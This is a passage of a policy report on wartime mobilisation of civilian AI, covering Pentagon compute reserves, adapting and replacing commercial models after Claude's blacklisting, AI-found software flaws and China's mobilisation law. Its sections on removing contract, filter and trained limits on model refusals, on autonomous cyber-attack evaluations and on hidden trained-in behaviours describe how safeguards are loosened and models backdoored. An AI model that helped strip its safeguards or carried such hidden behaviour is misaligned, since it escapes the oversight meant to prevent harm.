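Pausing training has a drawback for the military as well. The largest clusters mostly serve the developers of the leading models, so a long call-up could delay the next model that the Pentagon wants to use. A pause of a few weeks would hardly matter, but in a war that lasted a year or more, officials would have to choose between running today's models more widely and getting better ones sooner.

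The government would pay for the chips it used, but not necessarily for the harm to displaced customers. A refund does little for a start-up that misses a product launch. Those customers might also sue, and the Defense Production Act's liability protection might not cover a company acting only under a voluntary agreement with the Pentagon. The simplest remedy is for providers to write the call-up into customers' contracts from the start and charge less to those who agree to be displaced. The government could also attach a priority rating to the agreement when it activates the reserve.

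Cloud companies would need a reason to join. Airlines pledge aircraft in return for peacetime military business, and Chenoweth warned after the Gulf War that this incentive would weaken as the military flew less. Military demand for computing is growing but is still small next to the commercial market. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes nearly $30 billion for AI infrastructure, according to the Special Competitive Studies Project, while five large technology companies planned to invest almost $700 billion in 2026, most of it in AI infrastructure. The Pentagon could reserve its cloud contracts for companies that join. That might well persuade a cloud company that already sells to the government, but it would matter less to an AI developer whose customers already want more computing than its chips can provide.

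Paying for 20% extra capacity, as the blueprint suggests, would appeal to both. But while chips are scarce, the government would mainly be outbidding other buyers for the same supply. The extra money would increase the total supply only once chip factories had expanded.

### Data centres on military bases

The armed forces are also inviting companies to build data centres on military land. In October 2025 the Air Force offered sites at five bases, including Edwards in California and Robins in Georgia, for projects of at least 100 megawatts. *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that the Army offered land at nine more bases in November 2026, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood. The published terms of these projects do not create a military reserve, although the projects resemble one.

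Private companies will finance, own and run the Air Force sites, mainly for commercial customers. The Air Force is "neither requiring nor guaranteeing" that it will use them, according to its *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?*. A military customer that wanted computing there would have to negotiate a separate agreement, as it would with any other commercial data centre.

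The Air Force does reserve electricity. If a developer builds a dedicated power source, the base gets first refusal on its power during a grid failure. The Army likewise will not consider proposals for a data centre without a power station. Both services seem more interested in rent and reliable power than in chips.

The Air Force plans to move the base fence where it can, so that data centre staff can come and go without passing through military security. If the fence moves, the site starts out no closer to accreditation than an ordinary commercial one, even though it is on base land. It would still be close to military buildings and perhaps to their network cables, which could save some time on access. Commercial customers would have their servers beside a target that an enemy may lawfully attack.

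A lease could turn such a site into a reserve if it gave the military the right to use a stated number of chips within a stated time, and required the owner to keep part of the building and its staff ready for classified work. Companies would presumably offer less rent for a lease with these terms. The Army was still inviting proposals in late November 2026, so it had time to ask for them.

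## Adapting commercial models for military use

A military that has secured enough chips, whether by lease, reserve contract or order, still needs a model to run on them. The hypothetical nine-month conversion allowed three months for adapting the model, but real figures are scarce. Companies and governments have announced when they delivered models and when people could start using them, but they rarely disclose how long engineers spent changing and testing a model in between.

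### Delivering the weights

Copying a model takes little time. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fill one terabyte. They fit on a portable drive, and a link that carries 10 gigabits a second could copy them in about 13 minutes.

The precautions for moving a model's weights onto a closed network take longer than copying the files. Officials have to authorise the transfer, couriers have to guard the drive, and technicians have to scan it before they connect it to the network. Technicians can also compare a digital fingerprint of the files before and after the transfer to detect any changes. They must also transfer the software that runs the weights, and it has to work with the network's chips. Web search, file storage and other parts of a commercial chatbot are separate programs on the company's servers, so engineers must rebuild them inside the network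 or do without them.

The most detailed public timetable is for Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* said the company would work with Microsoft to install "o1 or another o-series model". That wording allowed for o3, which OpenAI released publicly in April 2025, after the agreement. Los Alamos announced 134 days after that release that o3 was running on Venado. By then, OpenAI had also released GPT-5.

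Lehane told Congress that the laboratory could use o3 securely because it already had the computing capacity. The laboratory did have the chips, but they seem not to have been on the secure network yet. If the dates in Keating's article are right, the model's weights arrived about three months before Venado moved to that network.

Venado is good evidence about delivery but not about the later steps. Scientists from three nuclear weapons laboratories share its 2,560 main AI chips for work such as studying how plutonium ages. Los Alamos National Laboratory did not mention fine-tuning, and this kind of research does not need live sensor data or a link to planning software.

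### Contracts, filters and training

Suppose an intelligence officer asks a model to summarise an intercepted conversation about building a bomb. The company's contract might forbid that kind of surveillance. A filter, a separate program that screens requests and answers, might block the request because it mentions explosives. The model might also decline because its developer trained it to avoid the subject. Removing any one of these restrictions would leave the others in place.

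| Limit | Where it is | Work needed to change it | Documented time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | In the agreement or usage policy | Negotiation and signatures | About a week or less in one case |
| Filter | In software around the model | New settings or new software, then tests | None published |
| Trained behaviour | In the weights | More training, new tests and delivery of new weights | None published |

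The only documented timeline for changing a contract is OpenAI's. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks hours after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic on 27 February 2026, and had amended it by 6 March. A contract can change this fast only when both sides want the change.

Companies can easily adjust filters for each customer when they run the model themselves. Inside a closed network, someone has to install the filter as an additional program, and its owner cannot adjust it from outside.

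Trained behaviour is the hardest of the three to change because it is spread across the weights, with no single rule to delete. After further training, engineers have to check that the model has not become worse at other tasks or started to help with requests it should still decline. The developer is usually best placed to do this work because it has the original training data and tests.

Reports of companies loosening limits often leave it unclear whether they changed contract terms, filters or training. By February 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users for their Pentagon work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). "Guardrails" could mean any of the three, so the agreement is not evidence that anyone retrained a model.

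When Anthropic introduced Claude Gov for government customers in June 2025, it said that these models refused less often when working with classified information. The company kept its contractual limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, so a model that refuses less often can still come with a stricter contract than competing models.

### Supplying military documents

A commercial model contains little information about a particular unit's equipment, orders or recent intelligence. Engineers can supply this information with each question, without changing the model's weights. Search software selects passages that seem relevant from a store of documents and adds them to the question. The store can change every hour, and the software can withhold documents that a user has no clearance to see. But if the search misses a crucial report, the model answers without it.

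Fine-tuning instead trains the model on military material, which can teach it specialist vocabulary or the usual form of an intelligence report. But facts learned this way go out of date, and engineers cannot easily remove one document's influence later. If the training material is secret, only users cleared for it can use the model.

Fine-tuning also has to be repeated for each new model. If a better model appears every three months and fine-tuning takes one month, each model spends a third of its time at the frontier being prepared. Supplying documents with the question is therefore probably better for most wartime uses. No figures have been published for how long either method takes on a classified network. The Pentagon has set a deadline only for data sharing, under which any office that refuses to share data with a cleared user who has a valid purpose must justify the refusal within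 seven days.

### Replacing Claude in working systems

The Pentagon ordered Claude's removal in early 2026 because Anthropic would not drop its two limits on the model's use, and a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Claude was the first AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks. When the ban came, Gemini and ChatGPT were available only on unclassified systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. The replacements therefore had to be delivered and approved before most classified users could switch.

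A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple in itself (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said that Claude sat on top of existing software, much like a chatbot, and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon.

The surrounding software was harder to change. Palantir's Maven targeting system used prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) that its developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026).

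For example, a workflow might ask a model for the coordinates of every ship in a report and then plot them on a map. If a new model writes the coordinates in a different order, the map could show the ships in the wrong place or not at all. Engineers can find such faults by comparing both models' results on old reports, but they have to do this for every workflow. With four models and 50 workflows, they have 200 combinations to test.

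Some users went back to manual work in the meantime. One official said that staff who had previously used Claude to search large datasets were doing it by hand in Excel. Others delayed the switch away from Claude because they expected the government and Anthropic to settle.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth allowed six months to replace Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, thought that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. In early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

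In September, two weeks after Hegseth's deadline, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, reported that the move was 90% complete. He expected to finish that month. The replacement was late, but much faster than Saunders had expected. It is not public how much testing the Pentagon did in that time, or whether it waived any.

There is also no public test of whether the new models do the work as well as Claude. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. But he had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic, so he had a strong motive to praise the replacements. In March, one contractor had called Claude the best and complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In October, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) described it as still unclear whether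 the Pentagon had an adequate replacement. But the reports it cites on the difficulty of removing Claude date from March, so Michael's figure is better evidence of progress, though not of the new models' quality.

Users also need time to learn how a new model fails. Kahn warned that people would keep looking for Claude's usual mistakes while its replacement made different ones, and that the most experienced users would be most at risk. The Pentagon does run training, and in July 2026, for example, instructors in Hawaii taught sailors to build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. But nobody has published how long users take to learn to judge a new model's answers well.

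Michael concluded that the Pentagon should never again depend on one model. Having several would make the sudden loss of one less damaging, if engineers keep the alternatives tested and connected. A spare model that nobody has tried with Maven's workflows would save only the time needed to deliver it.

### The 30-day order

In January 2026 the Pentagon set a target that suppliers should be able to deploy their latest models to its users within 30 days of public release, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a guide to the new policy by the law firm Holland & Knight. The Pentagon will treat this as a main criterion in future purchases. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements on testing, security approval and contracting unless a statute imposes them.

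Meeting the 30-day rule for new versions of a model is realistic where the supplier is already on an approved platform, as Google's same-day release on GenAI.mil showed. Adding a supplier took far longer. In December 2025 officials said that ChatGPT and Grok would soon join GenAI.mil, but both arrived nearly nine months later, on 31 August 2026, and only for unclassified work, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The delay did not strictly break the rule, but in a crisis a government might need new suppliers as well as new versions.

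A deadline for the model also gives little indication of what the product around it will be able to do. ChatGPT Mil, OpenAI's version for GenAI.mil, launched with chat, files, projects and custom assistants, and the Pentagon said more features would follow. In September an official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil could not connect other software to its models or access the official's inbox. The official also could not build agents on it, despite the training in Hawaii, so access may have varied between offices.

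### Open-weight models as a shortcut

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so no company can withdraw it later or require a filter. Government engineers can fine-tune the model themselves, including to change when it declines requests, but they also have to do all the testing.

Licences can still restrict how a model is used. Meta's rules for its open-weight Llama models barred military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. That month Scale AI, a contractor, announced Defense Llama, a version fine-tuned for military work. Licences are harder to enforce abroad, and Chinese military researchers had already adapted a Llama model.

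In the nine-month example, an open-weight model would save only the month spent on the contract. On a network that already had accreditation and chips, the remaining steps would take four months instead of five. The larger gain is that the developer cannot refuse the way Anthropic did.

In December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and were some months behind the best closed ones. That gap hardly matters for translating or sorting documents, but it matters more for finding software flaws, because an opponent with a better model may find them first. The American military would also have good reason to distrust a Chinese model, since its developer could train in a harmful behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances and that testers might never trigger. American open-weight models avoid some of that risk but are less capable than the Chinese ones.

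A smaller contractor can adapt an open-weight model without paying to train one from scratch. Stone (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals and investors began calling small defence AI firms after Claude's removal. These firms could provide some of the support that a closed developer's engineers would otherwise give.

### Speed and reliability

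The Pentagon's January strategy declares that "speed wins", and there is a good argument for this. Leading models improve within months, so one that spends 18 months in certification is out of date before anyone uses it. Delay can also make work less reliable, because users stay with an older model that makes more mistakes. Field trials also find faults that laboratory tests miss, and the strategy calls for user feedback within days.

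Some evidence suggests that AI speeds up military work. OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* excerpts an article in which two officers said that Marines who tried generative AI sorted foreign articles, images and videos far faster than by hand. In the Iran war, AI-assisted software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours and helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets, according to a Washington Post report cited by Military Times. These accounts cover the speed and volume of the work but not its accuracy. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an error rate for language models in intelligence or targeting.

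The clearest known error nearly caused a confrontation with China. In spring 2026, during the Iran war, an intelligence report circulated across the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military made plans to intercept the ship, CNN revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). An analyst had misidentified the cargo and used AI to help prepare the report, according to The Straits Times' summary of CNN's findings, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

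*"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), from a newsletter that campaigns against AI targeting, relays more of CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public shipping data with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo, but it did not invent a cargo manifest. The analyst then used AI again to turn the false conclusion into a standard intelligence report. Two sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board when officials discovered the mistake, and two said that aircraft were already in the air.

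The story relies on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not comment. CNN's sources did not name the chatbot, so outsiders cannot tell whether better adaptation would have prevented the error. The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first, because officers expect a report in the standard format to have passed an analyst's checks, and a language model can produce that format in seconds without those checks.

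The war's most notorious mistake is much weaker evidence against language models. In late February an American missile hit an Iranian primary school and killed more than 150 people, many of them children. Critics quickly suspected AI, but former military officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans (Albergotti 2026, *Humans—not AI—are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Investigators later found that staff had missed an analyst's note and that military systems did not share information, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Military Times cites a CNN report that the coordinates came from outdated intelligence.

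If those findings are right, the failure was that data did not reach the people who needed it. A well-integrated model might even have found the note, but a faster model without access to it would have produced the same wrong target sooner.

Pressure to use AI everywhere adds to the risk. Under the January strategy, the Pentagon will review the resources of exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI. One official told Vincent that staff must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. According to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026), the Pentagon also uses AI to write reports that Congress requires, and it is unclear how it checks them. An error in such a report could mislead the people who oversee military spending, but they would usually have more time to correct it than an officer deciding whether to board a ship, who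 may have only hours.

The 30-day target therefore seems reasonable for office work and for sorting material that an analyst will read anyway. For reports that could lead to the use of force, the important safeguard is having a person check the original evidence, which need not take long. Checking 1,000 targets for 30 minutes each would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 analysts. The US military could probably spare that many, but the analysts would need access to notes like the one that staff missed before the school strike.

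## Turning cyber defence tools to attack

Cyber defence tools can probably be converted to military use faster than a data centre or a chatbot, up to the point where somebody has to attack a real target. A model that looks for flaws in code can do much of its work without the military documents and working links to military software that a model drafting intelligence reports needs, because an enemy often runs the same commercial software as everybody else. The search is also the same whether the finder means to repair a flaw or exploit it, which is one reason states would struggle to verify a limit on cyber tools.

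### From a flaw to a military effect

Suppose a model finds a flaw in a firewall that an enemy's air defence headquarters may use. Somebody then has to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, to prove that the flaw is usable. Defenders write exploits too, because a software team with 200 bug reports needs to know which bugs are dangerous.

Commercial models speed up both steps. In July 2026 Adam Kues of the security company Searchlight Cyber built an attack on WordPress, the software behind many websites, using a model that OpenAI sells to subscribers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT*. The attack needed no password. Building it took just over ten hours of model time and cost about $25, according to Securonix's *One missing array element*.

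The later steps depend much more on facts outside the code. An intelligence agency has to learn who uses the firewall, what lies behind it and whether the target is lawful. A model can sort this intelligence but can't supply what nobody has collected. Hackers then have to break in and remain undetected, often for months. Finally, a commander has to want a particular effect, such as disabling a radar at a certain hour, and have the authority to order it. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant before researchers exposed it in 2010, required detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment as well as several previously unknown flaws in Windows.

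AI models may help an attacker most when the attacker already knows the target well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that studying a target takes six months, finding and proving a flaw takes two, and getting in takes one. If the study and the search run side by side, the operation takes seven months, six for the study and one to get in, so a model that cuts the search to a day saves no time. But if the attacker studied the target years ago and a software update has just closed the old way in, the same model cuts the wait from three months to about one.

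### Mythos and Daybreak

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It gave access to members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies and vetted researchers, to search widely used software for flaws. Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* counts roughly 40 software vendors with early access. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* lists Mozilla, Cloudflare, Oracle and the UK government among those that soon praised the model. Anthropic reported that by the launch Mythos had found thousands of zero-day flaws, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers.

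In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, Anthropic attributes this skill to general ability at coding and reasoning. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sees the same pattern across the industry. If they are right, a company can hardly build better programming assistants without also making them better tools for attack.

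In AISI's short exercises, Mythos had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025. AISI's longer test was a simulated company network that took 32 steps to go from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos took over the whole network in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

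A later version of Mythos succeeded in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, focused on industrial control systems, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company network simulation in three of ten attempts. In February 2026 AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year. Both models then beat that trend. These results date from spring 2026, and the companies have released stronger models since.

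An attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. That would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 at Anthropic's launch prices of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. If three in ten attempts succeeded, each takeover would cost roughly $8,000 to $42,000. A human expert working for 20 hours might well be cheaper. But a military with enough chips could start a thousand copies of the model in an afternoon, while a skilled hacker takes years to train.

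The simulations were easier than a real attack in some ways. The model started with access to the network, which nobody was defending, and faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government account of trials in its own cyber defence, also warns that a high benchmark score may not carry over to real systems.

OpenAI has opened its restricted models to a wider group. Turner's *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak* (2026) reports that the company's Trusted Access for Cyber programme lets vetted users use certain models to find and fix flaws, and that Daybreak, announced on 12 May, builds on that programme. In June, more than 30 open-source projects, including Python and cURL, signed up for a related repair effort, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*.

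In August OpenAI split Daybreak access into two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue offers OpenAI's general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Red offers models for more advanced tasks, such as checking that an exploit works, including a specialist model called GPT-5.6-Cyber (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands Daybreak with specialist cyber model*). Both tiers are for approved defenders, and OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* lists identity checks among the possible safeguards for partners.

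The tiers make conversion easier because they do much of the adaptation in advance. OpenAI already maintains a model that will test exploits for approved customers. To give a military the same ability, OpenAI might only have to approve a new account and perhaps change the terms. Using the model on a classified network would still require the usual delivery and accreditation work, but searching commercial code for flaws need not involve any secrets until someone finds a flaw worth keeping secret.

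### The race over PHP

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In 2024 researchers found bugs in it that looked worrying but seemed impossible to exploit, so nobody fixed them. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that in 2026 a team called Calif used AI to build working attacks from these bugs. The attacks let someone run code on a vulnerable server without logging in. The AI's main contribution was to prove that the known bugs were dangerous.

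Calif reported the flaws to the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, and a secret repair effort followed that lasted months. The plan was to give the largest web hosts the fixes before they were published. The foundation blamed months of delay on one flaw on consensus decision-making and a shortage of specialists, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026). After the flaws' catalogue numbers leaked, the project brought the release forward to 21 October.

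Some attackers were trying exploits before the fixes were released. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes Amazon's finding that somebody tried the exploit on one of its decoy servers on 17 October, four days before the fix. Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of it. On the day of the release, Amazon saw several trial versions of an exploit, the earliest about 12 hours before the fixes came out, but it was unclear whether any of the attempts would have worked on a real system. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reported that day OpenAI's statement that AI found the flaws before attackers did. This is probably true of Calif's work earlier in the year, but attackers could still have learned of the flaws before defenders finished fixing them.

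Mass break-ins did not follow. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). One explanation is that the attack worked on a quiet test machine but tended to fail on a busy server, where other visitors' requests kept rearranging the memory. Whittaker also credits the secret repair effort and luck.

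The WordPress flaw in July was much easier to exploit. Attacks began ninety minutes after the fix came out, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack*. The US cyber agency CISA later gave federal offices three days to install the fix. The attacks came quickly partly because anyone can compare the old code with the new to see what the fix changed, and AI makes that comparison quick.

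For military purposes, the most revealing part of the PHP case is a small campaign that the security company Dream uncovered on 25 October. The attackers, apparently Chinese and using AI, had combined the PHP flaws with another exploit to take full control of 25 servers. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported 24 compromised firewalls after attacks on targets in four countries. A state can be satisfied with a few well-chosen victims, whereas a criminal gang would want thousands from a flaw this widespread.

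A month later, on 19 November, PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which remained because an October repair was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

### A company's stock of secret flaws

A company that audits the world's software ends up with a list of ways to break into it. In spring 2026 Anthropic had about 1,500 confirmed flaws found with Mythos and expected as many as 3,900, according to Risky Bulletin. In April more than 99% of the findings were still secret. Anthropic had published digital fingerprints of them so that it could later prove what it had found without revealing the flaws in the meantime. The first publication deadlines fell between July and September.

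Under Anthropic's rules, people check each finding before the company reports it to the software's owner, and publication follows on a timetable, according to SecPod's *What happens after Mythos finds a vulnerability*. Every flaw should therefore become public eventually, but the number of secret flaws need not shrink. If a company confirms 300 flaws a month and each stays secret for three months on average, it holds about 900 at any time. That number grows if flaws are found faster but not repaired faster.

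A government at war might ask for that list. It might be able to use the Defense Production Act's power to demand information from companies, though Congress meant that power to help officials run the Act, and a list of software flaws is very different from a survey of factories. A spy service might prefer to steal the list. Officials may also have less need to ask for it, because an agency with access to an advanced model can make its own. A 2026 executive order formalised the practice of sharing such models with the US government before release, according to *Cybersecurity after Mythos*, and the NSA already has its own access to Mythos.

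The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose the flaws it knows about or keep them secret. Under the charter the White House published in November 2017, an agency that learns of a new and still secret flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA. Other agencies then have five working days to declare an interest. A board that includes the Pentagon, the CIA and the departments of Homeland Security, Commerce and State weighs the flaw's usefulness for spying or attack against the damage if somebody else finds it. If the board cannot agree, it votes. Each year it reviews any decision to keep a flaw secret. The government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in the 2023 financial year and did not publish how many it kept secret.

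A flaw that Mythos finds for Anthropic or Mozilla falls outside this process, because the charter covers what government agencies know and puts no duty on companies. If the NSA runs Mythos and finds the same flaw, the NSA should submit it. The rules are less clear when a company passes a flaw to an agency. The charter sensibly exempts flaws that researchers report for rapid disclosure. It also allows confidentiality agreements with private or foreign partners to restrict what the government discloses, so a badly drafted contract could keep a flaw from reaching the board.

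Officials designed the process for dozens of flaws a year, or perhaps hundreds. If agencies' own models began to find thousands, allowing five working days for each would be hard to sustain, and the board might have to decide by category. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, argues that decisions about such models are too important to leave to one company, and calls for independent audits and compulsory publication of overall results. Publishing the number of undisclosed flaws a company holds, and their average age, would be an easy first step.

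### Who may attack

American law lets very few people carry out the later stages of an attack. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into somebody else's computer, with no exception for a victim who retaliates. It exempts authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The armed forces act under their own authority, and a 2018 law treats their secret cyber operations as traditional military activity, so the Pentagon does not need the presidential finding that covert action requires.

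Companies are already allowed to sell exploits to the government and build its tools, and some proposals would expand their role. The White House's cyber strategy of March 2026 promised incentives for private firms to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. "Disrupt" could mean getting a court order to shut down rented servers, as Microsoft has done for years, or hacking. The Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act, a bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in August 2025, would go much further by letting the President license private parties to act abroad against people involved in cybercrime. This would revive the letters of marque that once allowed private ships to capture enemy vessels.

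Supporters of licensing firms to strike back can point out that companies often see an attack first and employ many of the best engineers. In a crisis, licensed firms would add skilled people whom a government cannot recruit quickly. But attackers routinely work through computers they have hijacked, so a firm that strikes back could disable a hospital's server. Two firms working in the same enemy network could also expose each other, or ruin an intelligence operation that neither knew about. And the targeted state would probably treat a licensed attack as an attack by the United States. Hiring firms to find flaws, while officials choose the targets and carry out the attacks, would bring most of the benefit with far less risk.

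### Whether defenders gain more

Defenders have some real advantages that support the optimistic case. They can search their own source code before they release it, and one repair protects every customer who installs it. Defenders also got Mythos first. AISI's staff spent two weeks using several leading models to search a copy of their own research platform for faults, and found and fixed several real ones. If a program contains a limited number of flaws, each repair also removes one that an attacker might have used.

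*Cybersecurity after Mythos* discusses this question through an image from the security expert Dan Geer, who asked whether one can count flaws as one might count frogs in a pond. Even if one can, defenders have to find nearly all of them. Suppose they repair a share *f* of the usable flaws in a program, and an attacker independently finds *k* of the original ones. The chance that at least one of the attacker's flaws still works is about

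1 − *f*ᵏ.

If defenders have repaired 90% of the flaws in their software and an attacker finds ten, the chance that at least one is still unrepaired is 65%. With 99% repaired, it falls to about 10%. Defenders do better if both sides use similar models, because the models will tend to find the same flaws. They do worse if new code adds flaws as fast as they repair old ones, which could easily happen with AI-written software.

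Raw counts of flaws also exaggerate the gain. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* reports that Mozilla found 271 flaws in Firefox with Mythos, but only three warranted an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Restricted access gives defenders only a limited head start. Open-weight models trailed the leading ones at cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months in 2025. AISI has since measured a narrower gap, but cautions that open models may not match the jump that Mythos made.

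The best reply to the optimists is that defenders have to do more than find flaws. PHP's maintainers knew about a flaw for two years, according to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026). Defenders also have to write each repair, test it and persuade millions of owners to install it, and many of the projects involved have hardly any money. AI is helping with repairs too. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that it helped to test the PHP fixes, but it cannot make the owner of a neglected server install them.

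Over several years, defenders with staff and money will probably gain the advantage, while old and badly maintained systems become more dangerous. A war would be fought largely in the period between a flaw's discovery and its repair, when the attacker has the advantage. But any update can make part of a stockpile of flaws useless overnight, and the more widely companies use these models for defence, the sooner that happens. A government that wanted to attack through commercial software would do better to maintain good models, trained people and up-to-date knowledge of its targets than to stockpile flaws.

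## How China could mobilise its civilian computing and models

A Chinese company would probably find it much harder than an American one to refuse a wartime demand for its chips or models. China has had a National Defence Mobilisation Law since 2010, and its first revision took effect on 1 October 2026. The revised law defines mobilisation as measures that ensure a rapid move between peace and war and "convert economic and social strength into national defense capabilities", in the English wording of China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026).

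### The mobilisation law

Under China's National Defence Mobilisation Law, as set out in People's Daily's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), the legislature's Standing Committee decides on full or partial mobilisation and the President issues the order. If a direct threat needs an immediate response, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, can act at once while reporting to the Standing Committee.

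The revised National Defence Mobilisation Law widens the grounds for mobilising. The 2010 version, *中华人民共和国国防动员法*, listed threats to sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity and security. The revision adds "development interests", which the Taiwanese outlet i-Media, in *大陸國防動員法16年來首次大修* (2026), takes to include overseas interests and technology supply chains. On that reading, a foreign embargo on AI chips might be enough to justify mobilisation. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that the government could probably use the law in a confrontation short of war.

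A National Defence Mobilisation Commission coordinates mobilisation under the Communist Party's central leadership, and local commissions do the same down to county level. *Amendment to China's National Defence Mobilisation Law* (2026), from the Polish research institute OSW, argues that the revision effectively removes state institutions from the decisions. The Standing Committee still formally decides, so this is a judgement about who holds power in practice.

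Each commission has an office that handles daily business, and one of its main peacetime jobs is to survey resources that could be useful in a war. The revised law makes this survey part of official statistics, requires regular updates and obliges companies to answer truthfully. If the survey covered AI chips, officials would know who owned which machines before a crisis began. In December 2025 the head of Shanghai's data bureau lectured the city's mobilisation office on making better use of data, according to its newsletter, *上海民防之声* (2026). This suggests that the offices are taking an interest in digital matters, but it is far from a plan to take over computing.

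The National People's Congress' April 2026 draft revision of the National Defence Mobilisation Law, *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)*, describes how officials would requisition property if reserves ran short. A military unit tells the local government what it needs. The government takes the item, registers it and gives the owner a receipt. The government and the military also arrange any modifications the unit needs. Afterwards the government restores the item, returns it and pays fair compensation for direct losses. Officials can fine a company that refuses and force it to comply.

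The final law goes further in at least one respect, since the title of the adopted chapter contains "expropriate" as well as "requisition". The Institute for the Study of War reports instead that the first word has replaced the second. Expropriation allows the government to keep what it takes, whereas requisitioned property is returned, as i-Media explains. Special measures must still meet tests of "necessity, reasonableness, and timeliness", according to the data company Datenna (2026).

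A data centre fits easily within the draft's definition of civilian resources, which covers facilities, equipment, sites and other goods. Model weights fit less well because they are files, but other articles mention software and data. A company assigned a military research or production task must keep stocks of both, and its suppliers must serve it first once mobilisation begins.

Hoffman concludes in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* that the law treats a model such as Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, as an asset the state can mobilise. That is probably right in practice, since a Chinese developer would take a considerable risk by disputing the definition of "goods" during a war. The stockpiling duty, however, applies only to companies with an assigned task.

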